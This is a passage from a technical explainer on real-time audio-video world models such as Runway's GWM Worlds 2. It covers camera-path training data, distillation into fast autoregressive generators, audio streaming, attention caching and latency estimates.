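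As a camera moves, near objects shift across the picture more than distant ones, and software can use such differences to estimate the camera's path. EchoWM's pipeline does this over windows of about a minute before cutting them into short clips, so that neighbouring clips share one coordinate system. It then discards paths with jitter, sudden turns or implausible distances.

Zhang and colleagues also put distances on a common scale. They measure each clip's greatest distance from its starting point, take the 90th percentile of these distances across the whole dataset, and divide all movements by that number. They drop clips whose greatest distance exceeds it. If they scaled each clip by its own longest movement, a stroll and a sprint could both end up with a length of 1, and the model would lose the difference in speed.

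### EchoWM's training and results

No single source of video had everything that EchoWM needed, so the team combined four:

| Source | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Games that the team recorded with scripted characters | Game sound, speech and a log of the controls | Real-world scenes and human players |
| Internet recordings of people playing games | Natural timing and more varied speech | Control logs |
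| Scenes rendered in Unreal Engine, a game engine | Exact camera positions and control logs | Sound |
| General internet video | Real places, sounds and speech | Control logs and, in most clips, a reliable camera path |

Clips with good speech tend to have little camera movement. The camera's greatest distance from its starting point had a median of 3.9 units in the speech clips and 12.7 in clips the team chose for clear movement. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the model in three stages. They first trained all of an existing audio-video model on clips with rich sound and full descriptions. Next they froze that model and trained a small added branch that takes in the camera path, with the audio loss switched off. Finally they trained both parts together, more gently, on a smaller set of clips with both good sound and good camera movement.

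In the last two stages, the team removed the description of what happens from the text. A sentence such as "the camera turns left towards the bridge" would let the model predict the turn without using the camera numbers, and a player who later steered right might get no response. Runway can't leave out such descriptions entirely, because its users direct subjects through text actions. It would need labels such as "the rider moves forward", which describe the subject's action but leave the camera's movement to the numbers. EchoWM avoids the problem by offering less control. Users steer the camera, and the character's movement follows from what the model has learned, but they have no explicit control over jumping, attacking or handling objects.

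On the 158 navigation test cases in a benchmark called WBench, EchoWM had the highest average score of 22 entries, at 81.7 out of 100. LTX-2.3, the model that EchoWM's streaming generator builds on, averaged 74.2. EchoWM scored higher than LTX-2.3 for following navigation commands (87.2 against 66.4) but lower for keeping to the described scene and subject (79.4 against 85.2). Specialized training may have reduced the model's ability to follow text, which would be a more serious problem for a system that relies on free-form actions, such as GWM Worlds 2.

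A user study points to a similar weakness. Across 200 cases, annotators preferred EchoWM overall in 63% of judgments and the world model HappyOyster in 27%. But they preferred HappyOyster more often for following the requested scene and behaviour, by 29% to 14%, and rated most of the remaining pairs equally good.

None of these scores measures sound. For synchronization, Zhang and colleagues show four generated examples, each with frames and a picture of the sound wave. Their ablations, tests meant to show what each design choice contributes, are also mostly visual examples. They compare EchoWM with another team's model, LingBot-World-v2, which differs in many ways at once, so the better results can't be traced to the common distance scale or the viewpoint labels. Zhang and colleagues also announce an ablation of the mixture of tasks in the first training stage but report no result for it.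 The results show that the full method works for navigation, but not which parts of it are necessary.

### Making clips of rare events

Some events rarely appear in suitable footage, so Mao and colleagues generated clips of them to train Yume1.5, a world model without sound. They asked volunteers to describe events in four categories: everyday city life, science fiction, fantasy (such as a dragon breathing fire) and weather (such as a sudden downpour). They matched the descriptions with first-person images, which the video generator Wan2.2 turned into 10,000 clips. Only 4,000 passed a manual check, which suggests that generated training data would be unreliable without one.

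The team also used an AI model, InternVL3-78B, to rewrite the captions of real walking videos so that they emphasized events over scenery. One original caption described a European street in summer, with people at a café. Its replacement described people moving aside to avoid a street sprinkler. To keep the model being trained from losing its ability to generate other kinds of video, the team added 50,000 general clips, selected from 80,000 generated ones.

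Yume1.5's tests cover camera control and picture quality. None compares the model with a version trained without the 4,000 event clips, so it is unclear how much those clips improved its response to event descriptions. The finished model still sometimes shows vehicles moving backwards and people walking in reverse, which the team attributes to its limited size of 5 billion parameters.

### How mismatches show up

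Runway's list of limitations doesn't include one subject acting in another's place, one subject speaking in another's place, or sound that lags behind the picture. All three are plausible risks for a model of this kind, and each would look different to a user.

A player might tell the cat to jump off the bench, only for the gardener to jump instead, or for both to jump. One possible cause is training labels that name the wrong character for an action, because the model then learns that the name doesn't reliably indicate which character acts.

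Speech from the wrong mouth is easiest to notice in a conversation, such as when a woman asks for directions but a street sweeper's lips move. MOVA's team measured a related error by transcribing generated conversations and comparing each speaker's words with the prompt. Ovi had the highest error rate, which the team took as a sign that it often failed to match speech to the right person. The score is based on whichever pairing of voices with speakers fits best, so two characters who consistently spoke each other's lines could still get a perfect score.

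Improving lip movements can make a model more likely to give lines to the wrong people. MOVA can strengthen the influence of sound and picture on each other by running the network with and without the connection between them and exaggerating the difference. At 720p, this guidance improved both lip-sync scores but raised the speaker error from 0.149 to 0.218. The team attributes the higher error to the weaker relative influence of the text, which specifies who says what.

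Late sound is most obvious with impacts. At 24 frames per second, a delay of three frames puts the thud of a footstep 125 milliseconds after the foot lands. Grouping frames into latents makes precise timing harder here too, because a latent that covers four frames spans about 167 milliseconds, and the model has to encode whether the foot lands at the start or end of that span.

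## Turning a slow clip generator into a live one

After the WorldPrompt training, Runway's model could follow a timeline of actions, but it was still bidirectional and too slow to play. Solving one of these problems would not solve the other. A much faster bidirectional model would still need the player's inputs for the whole clip before it could show the first frame. An autoregressive model could accept new inputs, but if it needed half a minute for each moment, the player would wait that long to see what each input did.

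Measurements from an open project show how much each repair can contribute. *minWM* (2026) describes a complete pipeline for turning existing video generators into world models with camera control. The team converted two generators, Wan2.1 (1.3 billion parameters) and HY1.5 (8 billion), and timed each version up to its first frame on one A800 processor, leaving out the encoder and decoder:

| Version | Wan2.1 | HY1.5 |
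|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional, many denoising steps | 269 s | 771 s |
| Autoregressive, many denoising steps | 28.7 s | 81.0 s |
| Autoregressive, four denoising steps | 1.1 s | 3.4 s |

Generating frames in order shortened the wait for the first frames more than ninefold, because the model no longer had to finish all 77 before showing any. Cutting the number of steps shortened the wait by roughly another factor of 25. These figures are for waiting time, not frame rate, so the ninefold gain doesn't mean that the autoregressive model does a ninth of the work for the whole clip.

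Runway says only that it post-trained its bidirectional model into a real-time autoregressive one. It has explained more about how it did this for other models.

### Runway's published recipe

*Solaris* (Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Runway turned Gen-4.5, which needs dozens of denoising steps for a clip, into an interface model in three stages. The researchers first trained it to generate frames in order, then distilled the dozens of steps into a few, and finally trained the fast model on its own outputs so that the picture would stay stable over a long interaction. They aimed for a delay under about half a second, beyond which an interface stops feeling interactive. The paper gives each stage one sentence, without a step count or a training objective. Its user study compares Solaris with coded interfaces, not with versions that skipped a stage.

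Runway's *Towards Instant Video Generation* (2026), published a week after the GWM Worlds 2 announcement, gives more detail. It describes the same sequence of steps as Runway's general approach to real-time video. The post mentions GWM Worlds 2 as a recent release but doesn't state that the model was made this way, and two details differ. In the post, the user chooses one caption at the start and the model keeps every latent it has generated in context, while GWM Worlds 2 accepts new text actions as it runs and drops older frames. GWM Worlds 2 may use a similar method with some changes, but its announcement doesn't confirm this. The gen-ai.news summary of Runway's Latent Space discussion has no training details either.

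Other teams have published methods for each stage in full.

### Generating frames in order

The converted model has to learn the single step of the autoregressive formula, $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, c)$, where $x_i$ is frame $i$ (or, in many systems, a small group of latents), $x_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $c$ is the text and control inputs available by then. The bidirectional model never learned this step because it could always use later frames too.

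The usual way to teach the new task is teacher forcing. Developers take a real clip, add noise to one frame, and train the network to remove it using the real, clean frames that came before:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TF}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat u_\theta(x_{i,t},\, x_{<i},\, t,\, c) - (\varepsilon_i - x_i)\big\|^2$$

This is the flow-matching loss again, applied to one noisy frame $x_{i,t}$, with the clean history $x_{<i}$ as an extra input. For the shot of the character at the door, the network would receive real frames 1 to 19 and a noisy frame 20. To train on all 96 frames in one pass, developers place a clean copy of the clip next to the noisy one and restrict attention so that each noisy frame can use only itself and the clean frames before it.

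An alternative method, diffusion forcing, adds noise to the history as well. In *Causal Forcing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared it with teacher forcing on Wan2.1. Teacher forcing scored 3.34 on VisionReward, an automatic quality score that correlates well with human judgments, while diffusion forcing scored 1.58. They argue that a running model builds on finished frames, which have no added noise, so training on noisy history prepares it for the wrong input. Diffusion forcing scored higher for motion, but they attribute this to collapsing pictures, which the metric counts as movement.

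Teacher forcing may also damage what the original model learned. In *Mix Forcing*, Gao, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) point out that it cuts off each frame's access to later frames and also gives the network clean history, where it used to get frames that were all equally noisy. The network can then rely too heavily on copying from the clean frames. To prevent this, they keep training the model on ordinary bidirectional denoising alongside teacher forcing, and they report that this gives a better starting point for distillation than teacher forcing alone. Runway writes that its own architecture adapts "without losing what made it strong in the first place," but it publishes no measurements of quality before and after the conversion.

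Gao and colleagues also split their text much as WorldPrompt does. Each group of frames can use a lasting description of the environment and a local prompt for the current event. Earlier groups keep their original local prompts, so a new instruction affects only later frames and the system doesn't have to recompute its stored results for earlier ones.

### Cutting the number of denoising steps

A model that generates in order can still be far too slow to run live. Suppose one run of the network on one frame takes 10 milliseconds, and the model uses 40 denoising steps with two runs each. Many generators do one run with the prompt and one without, then exaggerate the difference between the two results to follow the prompt more closely. These figures are assumptions, since Runway gives none of them for GWM Worlds 2.

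| | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising steps | 40 | 4 |
| Network runs per step | 2 | 1 |
| Network runs per frame | 80 | 4 |
| Time per frame | 800 ms | 40 ms |
| Time for one second of video | 19.2 s | 0.96 s |

The second run disappears because the fast model learns to produce the exaggerated result directly. At 40 ms, the model just keeps within the 41.7 ms available for each frame at 24 frames per second. But each frame may take longer than that. *OmniForcing* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that streams video with sound. It computes attention results for each finished block without noise and stores them in a KV cache for later blocks. If that takes one more run per frame, the total in the example rises to 50 ms, which is too slow. Two denoising steps plus the extra run would take 30 ms.

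Distillation reaches this speed by training a new model, the student, to get results like those of the slow one, the teacher, in fewer steps. The teacher can't simply take four big steps itself, because the direction it predicts is right only for a small step, and a large one ends up in the wrong place.

Runway uses distribution matching distillation, or DMD, as do most of the published systems. The student generates a clip $\tilde x$ in a few steps, and the training program adds noise to it to produce $\tilde x_t$. Two networks then estimate a score, which is the direction in which to change the noisy clip to make it more probable. The frozen teacher estimates what would make it more probable as a good video. A second network, the critic, estimates what would make it more probable as an output of the student, and it keeps training on the student's latest clips. The difference between the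 two scores determines how to change the student's parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DMD}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(s_{\text{real}}(\tilde x_t, t) - s_{\text{fake}}(\tilde x_t, t)\big)\,\frac{\partial \tilde x}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

With the noise-mixing formula used here, this difference has a simple meaning. If $\hat x_{\text{real}}$ and $\hat x_{\text{fake}}$ are the clean clips that the teacher and the critic would predict from $\tilde x_t$, then

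$$s_{\text{real}} - s_{\text{fake}} = \frac{1-t}{t^2}\,\big(\hat x_{\text{real}} - \hat x_{\text{fake}}\big)$$

For example, if the teacher predicts 0.8 for one number in the latent at $t = 0.5$ and the critic predicts 0.6, the difference in scores is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and training pushes that number up in the student's output. Once the student's clips have the same distribution as the teacher's, the two predictions match and training stops pushing the number.

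Because DMD doesn't compare the student's clip with one correct clip, a bidirectional teacher can evaluate the whole clip even though the student generated it using only the past. Developers can therefore use the better bidirectional model as the teacher and still get a student that responds to a player.

### Why a model drifts, and how training can reduce it

CausVid, one of the first systems to turn a bidirectional video model into a fast autoregressive one, already used asymmetric DMD. But while its student trained, the history for each frame came from real videos. In use there are no real frames, and the model has to build on its own:

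$$\text{training: } x_{<i} \sim p_{\text{data}} \qquad\qquad \text{running: } \hat x_{<i} \sim p_\theta$$

Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it is a major cause of drift. If the door handle is slightly smeared in frame 20, the model has to generate frame 21 from a smeared handle, which it never encountered in training.

A toy calculation shows why the response to such errors matters so much. Let each frame add one unit of error and multiply the error it inherits by a factor $r$:

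$$e_i = r\,e_{i-1} + 1$$

After ten seconds, or 240 frames, the error is 240 units if $r = 1$. If the model amplifies inherited errors by 2% per frame ($r = 1.02$), the error is more than 5,700. If it corrects 2% of them per frame ($r = 0.98$), the error levels off at about 50. A real model's errors aren't a single number, but the example shows that a slight tendency to repair old mistakes can matter more than making fewer new ones.

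*Self Forcing* (2025) introduced a way to train against that tendency. During training, the student generates a sequence just as it would in use, building each new frame on the frames it has just made and on a KV cache. The loss applies to the complete video, so it penalizes small flaws that ruin later frames. This slows training, which has to wait for the student to generate the sequence. To limit the extra computation, the method uses a student with few denoising steps and calculates gradients through only a randomly chosen part of the process.

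Runway combines both approaches. It first runs DMD with real frames as history, which needs less memory and time, and then switches to history that the student generates. The company says most of the improvement comes from the second stage. It also found that sequences should start short and grow during training. If they are long from the start, the student's output drifts so far by the end that the teacher's guidance no longer relates to it.

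### A flaw in the student's starting point

DMD works well only if the student can already produce reasonable video in a few steps. To prepare the student, CausVid and *Self Forcing* recorded how the bidirectional teacher turned specific noise samples into clips, then trained the autoregressive student to predict the finished frames from the noisy versions. This is called ODE distillation, after the ordinary differential equation that describes the teacher's path from noise to video.

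Zhu and colleagues show that this asks for something impossible. For a bidirectional model, the noise of the whole clip determines every frame. The noise of one frame and its predecessors does not, because the result also depends on the noise in later frames. Suppose that, with identical noise up to frame 20, the teacher puts the door handle on the left or on the right depending on the noise in frame 60. The student has no access to frame 60. Training with a squared error then leads it to the average of all the possible answers:

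$$G^*(x_{i,t},\, x_{<i,t},\, t) = \mathbb{E}\big[x_i \mid x_{i,t},\, x_{<i,t},\, t\big]$$

If the left is −1 and the right is +1, and both are equally likely, predicting 0 gives an average squared error of 1, while predicting either side gives 2. The student with the lowest error therefore draws a blur across the middle of the door.

The team also tested whether DMD could fix this later. They started the autoregressive student with the parameters of a bidirectional model that already worked in a few steps, so the only remaining obstacle was the lack of access to future frames. After DMD, the student's results were still clearly worse than a bidirectional student's.

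Their method, Causal Forcing, adds a stage. It first uses teacher forcing to train a slow autoregressive model, then records that model's paths from noise to video, which depend only on the past, and trains the fast student on those. Asymmetric DMD follows as in *Self Forcing*. Zhu and colleagues tested the result on an H100 processor, with all of the fast models generating groups of three latents in four steps:

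| Model | Frames per second | Delay | Motion | VisionReward | Instruction following | Users' average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 (bidirectional) | 0.78 | 103 s | 61 | 5.28 | 42 | 2.29 |
| CausVid | 17.0 | 0.69 s | 62 | 5.74 | 12 | 4.27 |
| Self Forcing | 17.0 | 0.69 s | 57 | 5.82 | 48 | 2.87 |
| Causal Forcing | 17.0 | 0.69 s | 68 | 6.33 | 56 | 1.64 |

Higher is better for the first three scores, and lower is better for the rank that follows them. The three scores come from 100 prompts that the team chose for their complex movement, while the ranking comes from only ten people and ten prompts.

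A second comparison changes only the preparation stage and keeps the training data's quality the same. Motion scored 24 and VisionReward 3.33 with the older preparation, against 68 and 6.33 with the new one. This makes the new stage look more valuable than the table does, because the older preparation did much worse here than the published Self Forcing model. But the motion gap was even wider when the models generated one latent at a time, with a score of 2 for the older preparation, whose videos hardly moved, and 64 for the new one.

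### One latent at a time

A player's new inputs can take effect only when the next group starts, so larger groups can mean longer delays. Wan2.1 produces about 16 frames per second and compresses four frames into each latent, so a group of three latents covers about three quarters of a second. If the player tells the character to stop just after a group begins, the character may keep walking until the group ends.

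Generating one latent at a time shortens this wait but makes drift harder to prevent, because the model builds on its own output three times as often. Using fewer denoising steps makes each of those outputs less accurate as well. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Forcing++*, tackle both with a cheaper preparation stage. Causal Forcing has to generate and store a full path of about 48 steps for every training example. The new method, causal consistency distillation, takes a real frame with noise, lets the slow autoregressive model remove a little of it, and trains the student to predict the same finished frame from both versions:

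$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[w(t)\; d\big(G_\theta(x_{i,t},\, x_{<i},\, t),\; G_{\theta^-}(\hat x_{i,t-\Delta t},\, x_{<i},\, t-\Delta t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $G_\theta$ is the student, $\theta^-$ is a running average of its parameters, $d$ measures the distance between the two predictions, $w(t)$ weights each noise level, and $\hat x_{i,t-\Delta t}$ is the slightly cleaner frame. When there is no noise left, the student has to return the frame unchanged. Training pushes predictions at neighbouring noise levels to agree, which ties them to the clean frame step by step, up to pure noise. For 80,000 videos, this reduced the stage's processor time from about 11,600 to 2,900 A800 hours and removed the need to store 1,900 GiB of paths.

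The results on an A800, without decoding time, were as follows:

| Method | Frames per second | Delay to first frame | Motion | VisionReward | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Forcing, groups of three, 4 steps | 10.4 | 0.60 s | 68 | 6.33 | 56 |
| Causal Forcing++, single latents, 4 steps | 8.7 | 0.27 s | 71 | 6.80 | 47 |
| Causal Forcing++, single latents, 2 steps | 14.1 | 0.27 s | 64 | 6.66 | 51 |
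| Causal Forcing++, single latents, 1 step | 20.7 | 0.27 s | 66 | 5.41 | 38 |

The delay is the same for all three new versions because each uses four steps for the first latent. The two-step version balances speed and picture quality well. But every version that generated one latent at a time followed instructions less well, which would be a real drawback in a system that people control with text actions.

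Zhao and colleagues also tried preparing the student with DMD on real history. The first frames were sharper than with consistency distillation, but later ones drifted faster, with sudden camera shifts. After the final stage, the VisionReward score was about 0.5 lower. They attribute this to DMD concentrating the student on a narrow range of highly probable results. When errors in the history shift that range towards bad pictures, almost everything the student generates gets worse, whereas a broader range would still include some good pictures. Runway also prepares its student with DMD on real history, but uses a bidirectional teacher, while Zhao and colleagues used an autoregressive one. Their result is a reason to test consistency distillation in Runway's recipe, but it doesn't show that Runway made the wrong choice.

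### Keeping the controls through the conversion

The model must keep responding to the camera as it is converted into a faster one. *minWM* trains camera control into the bidirectional model first, then supplies the camera path in every later stage. During DMD, the student, the teacher and the critic all receive the same path. Otherwise, the teacher might push a correct left turn towards another movement that looks equally natural. For GWM Worlds 2, the equivalent would be to give all three networks the camera input and the text actions, with their timing.

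Neither Wan2.1 nor HY1.5 learned reliable camera control from real videos with software-estimated camera positions, even after the team filtered the videos further. Both models learned it from videos that the team had rendered or generated along known camera paths. The team suspects that errors in the estimated positions caused the failure but doesn't rule out other problems with its setup. EchoWM learned navigation with the help of estimated paths, though it also used exact ones from a game engine.

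HY1.5 ignored the camera input after one or two thousand training steps, began to follow it at around five thousand and followed it well at eight thousand. Training Wan2.1 on fewer than four clips at a time often failed, but 16 were enough for the whole pipeline.

### Streaming the sound as well

Adding sound to the conversion causes problems that video-only methods don't have. Su and colleagues worked with LTX-2, whose encoders produce 3 video latents and 25 audio latents per second. Because 25 isn't a multiple of 3, the audio latents can't be divided evenly among the video latents. The team therefore generates video and audio together in one-second blocks. Within a block, video and audio can use each other, and both can use earlier blocks but not later ones.

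Their first attempts at training failed completely. A one-second block has 1,152 video tokens but only 25 audio tokens, and LTX-2 processes sound in a separate stream. Near the start of a clip, an audio token that can no longer attend to the future has very few other tokens to attend to. Nearly all of its attention weight can land on one of them, and tiny changes in the network then produce enormous gradients. The team solved this by adding 16 learned tokens that contain no sound and have no position in time, and that every audio token can always attend to. Training still broke down with only one or two of these tokens, but with 16 it was stable and the test loss was 0.081. Giving the 16 tokens ordinary positions in time raised the loss to 0.402.

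The final system needs 5.7 seconds for a five-second clip at 480p, where LTX-2 needs 197. The first second is ready after 0.7 seconds, and from then on a single processor generates about 25 frames per second. The paper describes quality as on par with the original, which is true of the individual frames but less so of the match between picture and sound:

| Measure | LTX-2 | OmniForcing |
|---|---|---|
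| Video error (lower is better) | 125.4 | 137.2 |
| Audio error (lower is better) | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Match in meaning (higher is better) | 0.318 | 0.269 |
| Timing error (lower is better) | 0.384 | 0.392 |

Su and colleagues attribute the weaker match to the loss of future context. Their second training stage might also contribute, because it copies paths from a bidirectional teacher, a practice that *Causal Forcing* criticizes. They didn't test an autoregressive teacher.

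One-second blocks would also be frustrating in a game, because a player could wait almost a second for the current block to end before a sword stroke began. Runway's diagram shows a finer division, in which each frame has its own video, audio, text and camera tokens. This leaves even fewer audio tokens per step, but the unstable training that Su and colleagues ran into may not arise, because every token in Runway's design can also attend to the genesis prompt and the first frame. This means an audio token always has many other tokens to attend to.

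*Omni-LiveAvatar* (2026) describes a system for talking characters that doesn't use the extra tokens. The method first reduces the number of steps, then makes the model autoregressive, and finally trains it on its own output. It also lets the video use sound from slightly later in time, because sound is easier to generate and upcoming speech helps with lip movements. In an interactive world, the model would then have to generate the next moment's sound before the player's next input arrives.

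Training on generated history may help with timing as well as drift. *LiveAudio* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts a model that adds sound to video into one that works in blocks of a tenth of a second while the video plays. Making the model autoregressive worsened its synchronization. Asymmetric DMD, with a teacher that processes the whole clip's sound at once, then reduced the timing error to 0.395, below the original bidirectional model's 0.484. Synchformer, the network used to measure this error, also supplies LiveAudio's timing information, which may favour LiveAudio over other systems. But it can't explain the improvement over the bidirectional model, because both versions use that information.

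## Producing every frame on time

After distillation, a model may be fast enough on average, but a live world needs every frame on time. At 24 frames per second, the model has 1,000 / 24 ≈ 41.7 ms to produce each frame and its 2,000 samples of sound per channel. If a picture is late, the screen can keep showing the previous one, and a viewer may not notice. But a loudspeaker needs a new sample every 21 microseconds, and if none arrives, the listener hears a click or a gap.

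High throughput, meaning many finished frames per second, doesn't guarantee low latency. Suppose four processors each do a quarter of the work on a frame, one after another, taking 40 ms each. A finished frame comes out every 40 ms, which is fast enough, but each frame and the player input it reflects take 160 ms to pass through all four processors.

Autoregression limits this kind of overlap because GWM Worlds 2 can't finish frame 61 without the latent for frame 60. It doesn't need that frame's pixels, though, so one processor could decode frame 60 while others denoise frame 61.

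### One step of generation

To produce frame 60 of the greenhouse session, the transformer denoises the new video and audio latents together, using the genesis prompt, the first frame, the current inputs and the recent frames in its KV cache. A video decoder and an audio decoder then turn the latents into pixels and a sound wave.

Runway describes both decoders as causal, meaning they use only the current and earlier latents. A decoder for finished clips can also use later latents, which don't exist yet in a live session. Each decoder also has a cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess earlier latents for every frame. For sound, access to earlier latents affects quality as well as speed. A steady 440 Hz note completes 18⅓ cycles per frame, so each frame has to start a third of a cycle further into the wave than the one before. A decoder that generated each frame's 2,000 samples independently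 could easily get this wrong, and the note might click 24 times a second.

### Which tokens attend to which

In Runway's diagram, the global tokens, which represent the genesis prompt and the first frame, attend only to themselves. Each frame's video, audio and text tokens attend only to the global tokens, themselves and past frames that the model hasn't removed from the cache.

If $G$ is the set of global tokens, $F_n$ the video, audio and text tokens of frame $n$, and $W$ the number of past frames in the cache, the tokens that token $i$ can draw on are

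$$A(i) = \begin{cases} G & \text{if } i \in G \\ G \cup F_{n-W} \cup \dots \cup F_{n-1} \cup F_n & \text{if } i \in F_n \end{cases}$$

This formula is based on reading "themselves" as all three kinds of token in the frame together, the most natural reading of Runway's caption. The sound of water splashing from the watering can could then depend on the visible water, and vice versa. In the caption, Runway says that camera tokens attend to the global tokens, but not what else they attend to or how the camera input reaches the video tokens. The input evidently does reach them, since the view turns when the player moves the mouse.

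The attention pattern determines which results the model can reuse. The global tokens do not change during a session, so the system can compute their keys and values once, at the start. A finished frame attends only to itself, the past and the global tokens, so its keys and values also stay valid when new frames arrive. In a bidirectional model, one extra frame would change the results for all the others.

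Caching alone doesn't stop the cost from rising, because each new frame would have more past frames to attend to. GWM Worlds 2 therefore uses a sliding window, dropping the oldest frames from its cache as new ones come in, at the price of losing access to what they showed. With $N$ tokens per frame and $g$ global tokens, one run of one attention layer compares this many pairs:

$$C = N\,\big(g + (W+1)\,N\big)$$

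The number of frames generated so far doesn't appear in the formula. Runway gives none of these quantities, but suppose each frame has 3,600 tokens, as in the door shot, there are 4,000 global tokens, and the window holds 48 past frames, or two seconds. Each new frame then needs about 649 million comparisons, however long the session has lasted. If the model kept every past frame, a new frame would need 18.7 billion comparisons after one minute, which is 29 times as many, and 287 times as many after ten minutes. The cache would also take up more memory as the session went on.

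*Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (Stevenson, Bignell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft model that uses a much smaller window to generate gameplay from the video game *Bleeding Edge*. Its context holds nine frames, each with 540 image tokens and 16 tokens for the player's controls, for a total of 5,004. The model's large network runs only once per frame, drafting the next picture and compressing the context into 512 tokens. A second network, half the size, then refines the draft using only the compressed context. The model reaches 17 frames per second on one H100 processor, more than 79 times the speed of its predecessor.

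A cache with a fixed maximum size also helps engineers reduce the time that processors lose when they start many small computations. According to *The Infrastructure Behind Runway Characters*, an article from the venture capital firm Amplify Partners, Runway's engineers recorded the whole sequence of commands once and replayed it for each step. A recording works only if the data keep the same size and place in memory, so the server reserves the full cache when it starts, fills it with padding and writes new frames into the reserved space. A mask blocks attention to the padding, which would otherwise take weight away from real tokens. The same technique would suit the sliding window in GWM Worlds 2, but Runway's announcement doesn't mention it.

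### Steps that cover several frames

One step need not produce just one video frame. In Runway Characters, it produces four. Runway (2026) gives the timings in *Building Runway Characters*. At 24 frames per second, the system needs a new group of four every 167 ms. Denoising a group takes 151 ms and decoding it takes 119 ms. Done one after the other, they would take 270 ms, which is only about 15 frames per second. Runway therefore decodes each group on a separate processor while the next group is being denoised, and the time per step falls to the longer of the two:

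$$\max(151,\,119) = 151\ \text{ms} < 167\ \text{ms}$$

Runway advertises 37 ms of model time per frame, which is 151 ms divided by four. This figure measures throughput. Each group of frames is ready 270 ms after its step begins, because it has to go through both stages.

Amplify Partners reports a latency below 160 ms for Characters. That probably refers to one denoising step, since the same article gives a response time to speech of just under 1.75 seconds.

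Runway doesn't say how many frames GWM Worlds 2 generates per step. If it generates four, an input must wait up to 167 ms for the next step to start, and 83 ms on average. With one frame per step, it would wait up to 42 ms, and 21 ms on average. A larger group of frames would probably also take longer to compute, which would delay the first frame in the group.

Four-frame steps would also cause a problem for the camera. WorldPrompt has a camera value for every frame, but when a step starts, the player hasn't yet made the movements for its four frames. The system would have to predict them or use the movements from the previous 167 ms. If it used the earlier movements, the view would lag behind the mouse.

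### Published timings from two other systems

Characters needs 1.75 seconds to respond to speech. A voice agent, which processes the speech and supplies the reply, takes 1,185 ms of that, and the video pipeline takes 567 ms. The network adds about 200 ms in each direction, so the user waits roughly 2.15 seconds.

The GWM Worlds 2 demo has no voice agent, and a key press sends a prewritten text action instead. The 567 ms for video is therefore a better estimate of the demo's delay than the full 1.75 seconds, but only a rough one because the models differ. Denoising and decoding take about half of the 567 ms, and Runway doesn't itemize the rest. Some of it may be buffering, which Characters uses to deliver picture and sound together.

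Alibaba's conversational model, Wan-Streamer, has a much shorter reported delay, about 200 ms from input to decoded response. It works in units of 160 ms, which at 25 frames per second also means four frames. *Wan-Streamer v0.1* (2026) describes using one processor to take in the user's speech and video, update the model's state and decode the output, and another only to denoise. To keep up, denoising and the transfer of data between the processors must fit within 160 ms. The total delay can be longer than one unit without slowing the stream because work on neighbouring units overlaps.

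The total of about 550 ms includes 350 ms for the network, which the team assumed rather than measured. The count starts only once a full 160 ms unit of input is available, so the delay from a user's actual movement ranges from about 550 ms, if the user moves at the end of a unit, to about 710 ms, if the user moves at the start. The 200 ms before network delay is the time until the output can reflect the latest input. That output may just show the character listening, so the character may take longer than 200 ms to start answering after the user stops talking.

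| | Runway Characters | Wan-Streamer v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per step | 4 | 4 |
| Time available per step | 167 ms | 160 ms |
| Delay without the network | 1.75 s | About 0.2 s |
| Start of the count | The user stops speaking | A full unit of input is available |
| End of the count | First frame of the response | Decoded response unit |
| Allowance for the network | 0.4 s | 0.35 s |
| Total | About 2.15 s | About 0.55 s |

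The gap between the totals is hard to interpret because they have different starting and end points, which can produce very different numbers even for a single product. For OpenAI's GPT-4o voice system, *Wan-Streamer v0.1* lists figures ranging from 232 ms for an audio response to a target of about 800 ms from voice to voice.

Wan-Streamer also generates a smaller picture than GWM Worlds 2. In *Wan-Streamer v0.2*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) raised its resolution from 192 × 336 to 640 × 368, about 3.7 times as many pixels, without increasing the delay. They split the video tokens of each unit across several processors, but not the audio tokens, which are so few that the extra communication would have outweighed the gain. *Video = World + Event Stream* reports the same resolution and timings for version 0.3. A 720p frame has almost four times as many pixels as a 640 × 368 frame, so Runway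 would need more computing power, a more efficient model or stronger compression to match the 200 ms.

### From key press to screen

These timings allow a rough estimate for GWM Worlds 2. Suppose a player presses W in Runway's demo, which sends the text action "The character moves forward". The demo streams picture and sound through LiveKit, a system for live video, so the key press has to reach a server and the new frame has to travel back.

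*EyeNexus* (2025), a paper on streaming virtual-reality games from remote computers, reports average latencies of 69 to 87 ms over Wi-Fi, depending on resolution. The estimate below allows 80 ms in total for streaming. It uses the denoising and decoding times of Characters for a four-frame step and a quarter of those times for a single frame. The single-frame assumption is optimistic because processors usually handle small steps less efficiently. The estimate also assumes that the system encodes the prewritten text in advance and keeps no finished frames waiting.

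| Stage | One frame per step | Four frames per step | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press reaches the server | 20 ms | 20 ms | Assumed |
| Average wait for the next step | 21 ms | 83 ms | Half the length of a step |
| Denoising | 38 ms | 151 ms | Characters, or a quarter of its time |
| Decoding | 30 ms | 119 ms | Characters, or a quarter of its time |
| New frame reaches the screen | 60 ms | 60 ms | Assumed |
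| **Total** | **169 ms** | **433 ms** | |

With four-frame steps, the delay after a key press would vary between 350 and 517 ms depending on when during a step the player pressed the key, so the controls could feel uneven as well as slow.

The network connection could add as much delay as the model. If the network and streaming took 400 ms, the round trip that Runway allows for Characters, the total would rise to 489 ms for one-frame steps and 753 ms for four-frame steps. The first is just under the half-second limit that Alaluf and colleagues set for Solaris, and the second is well above it.

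The estimate also covers only the first frame that can differ. That frame may show only a slightly shifted foot, and the player may need several more frames to recognize a step forward.

### What a late frame looks like

Runway says its live clips ran at 24 frames per second, which implies sufficient throughput, but it doesn't report how often a frame was late. Some delays are likely in a public service. Runway writes that real-time models have to keep up with playback on hardware that several sessions share, so heavy use by one player could slow another's world.

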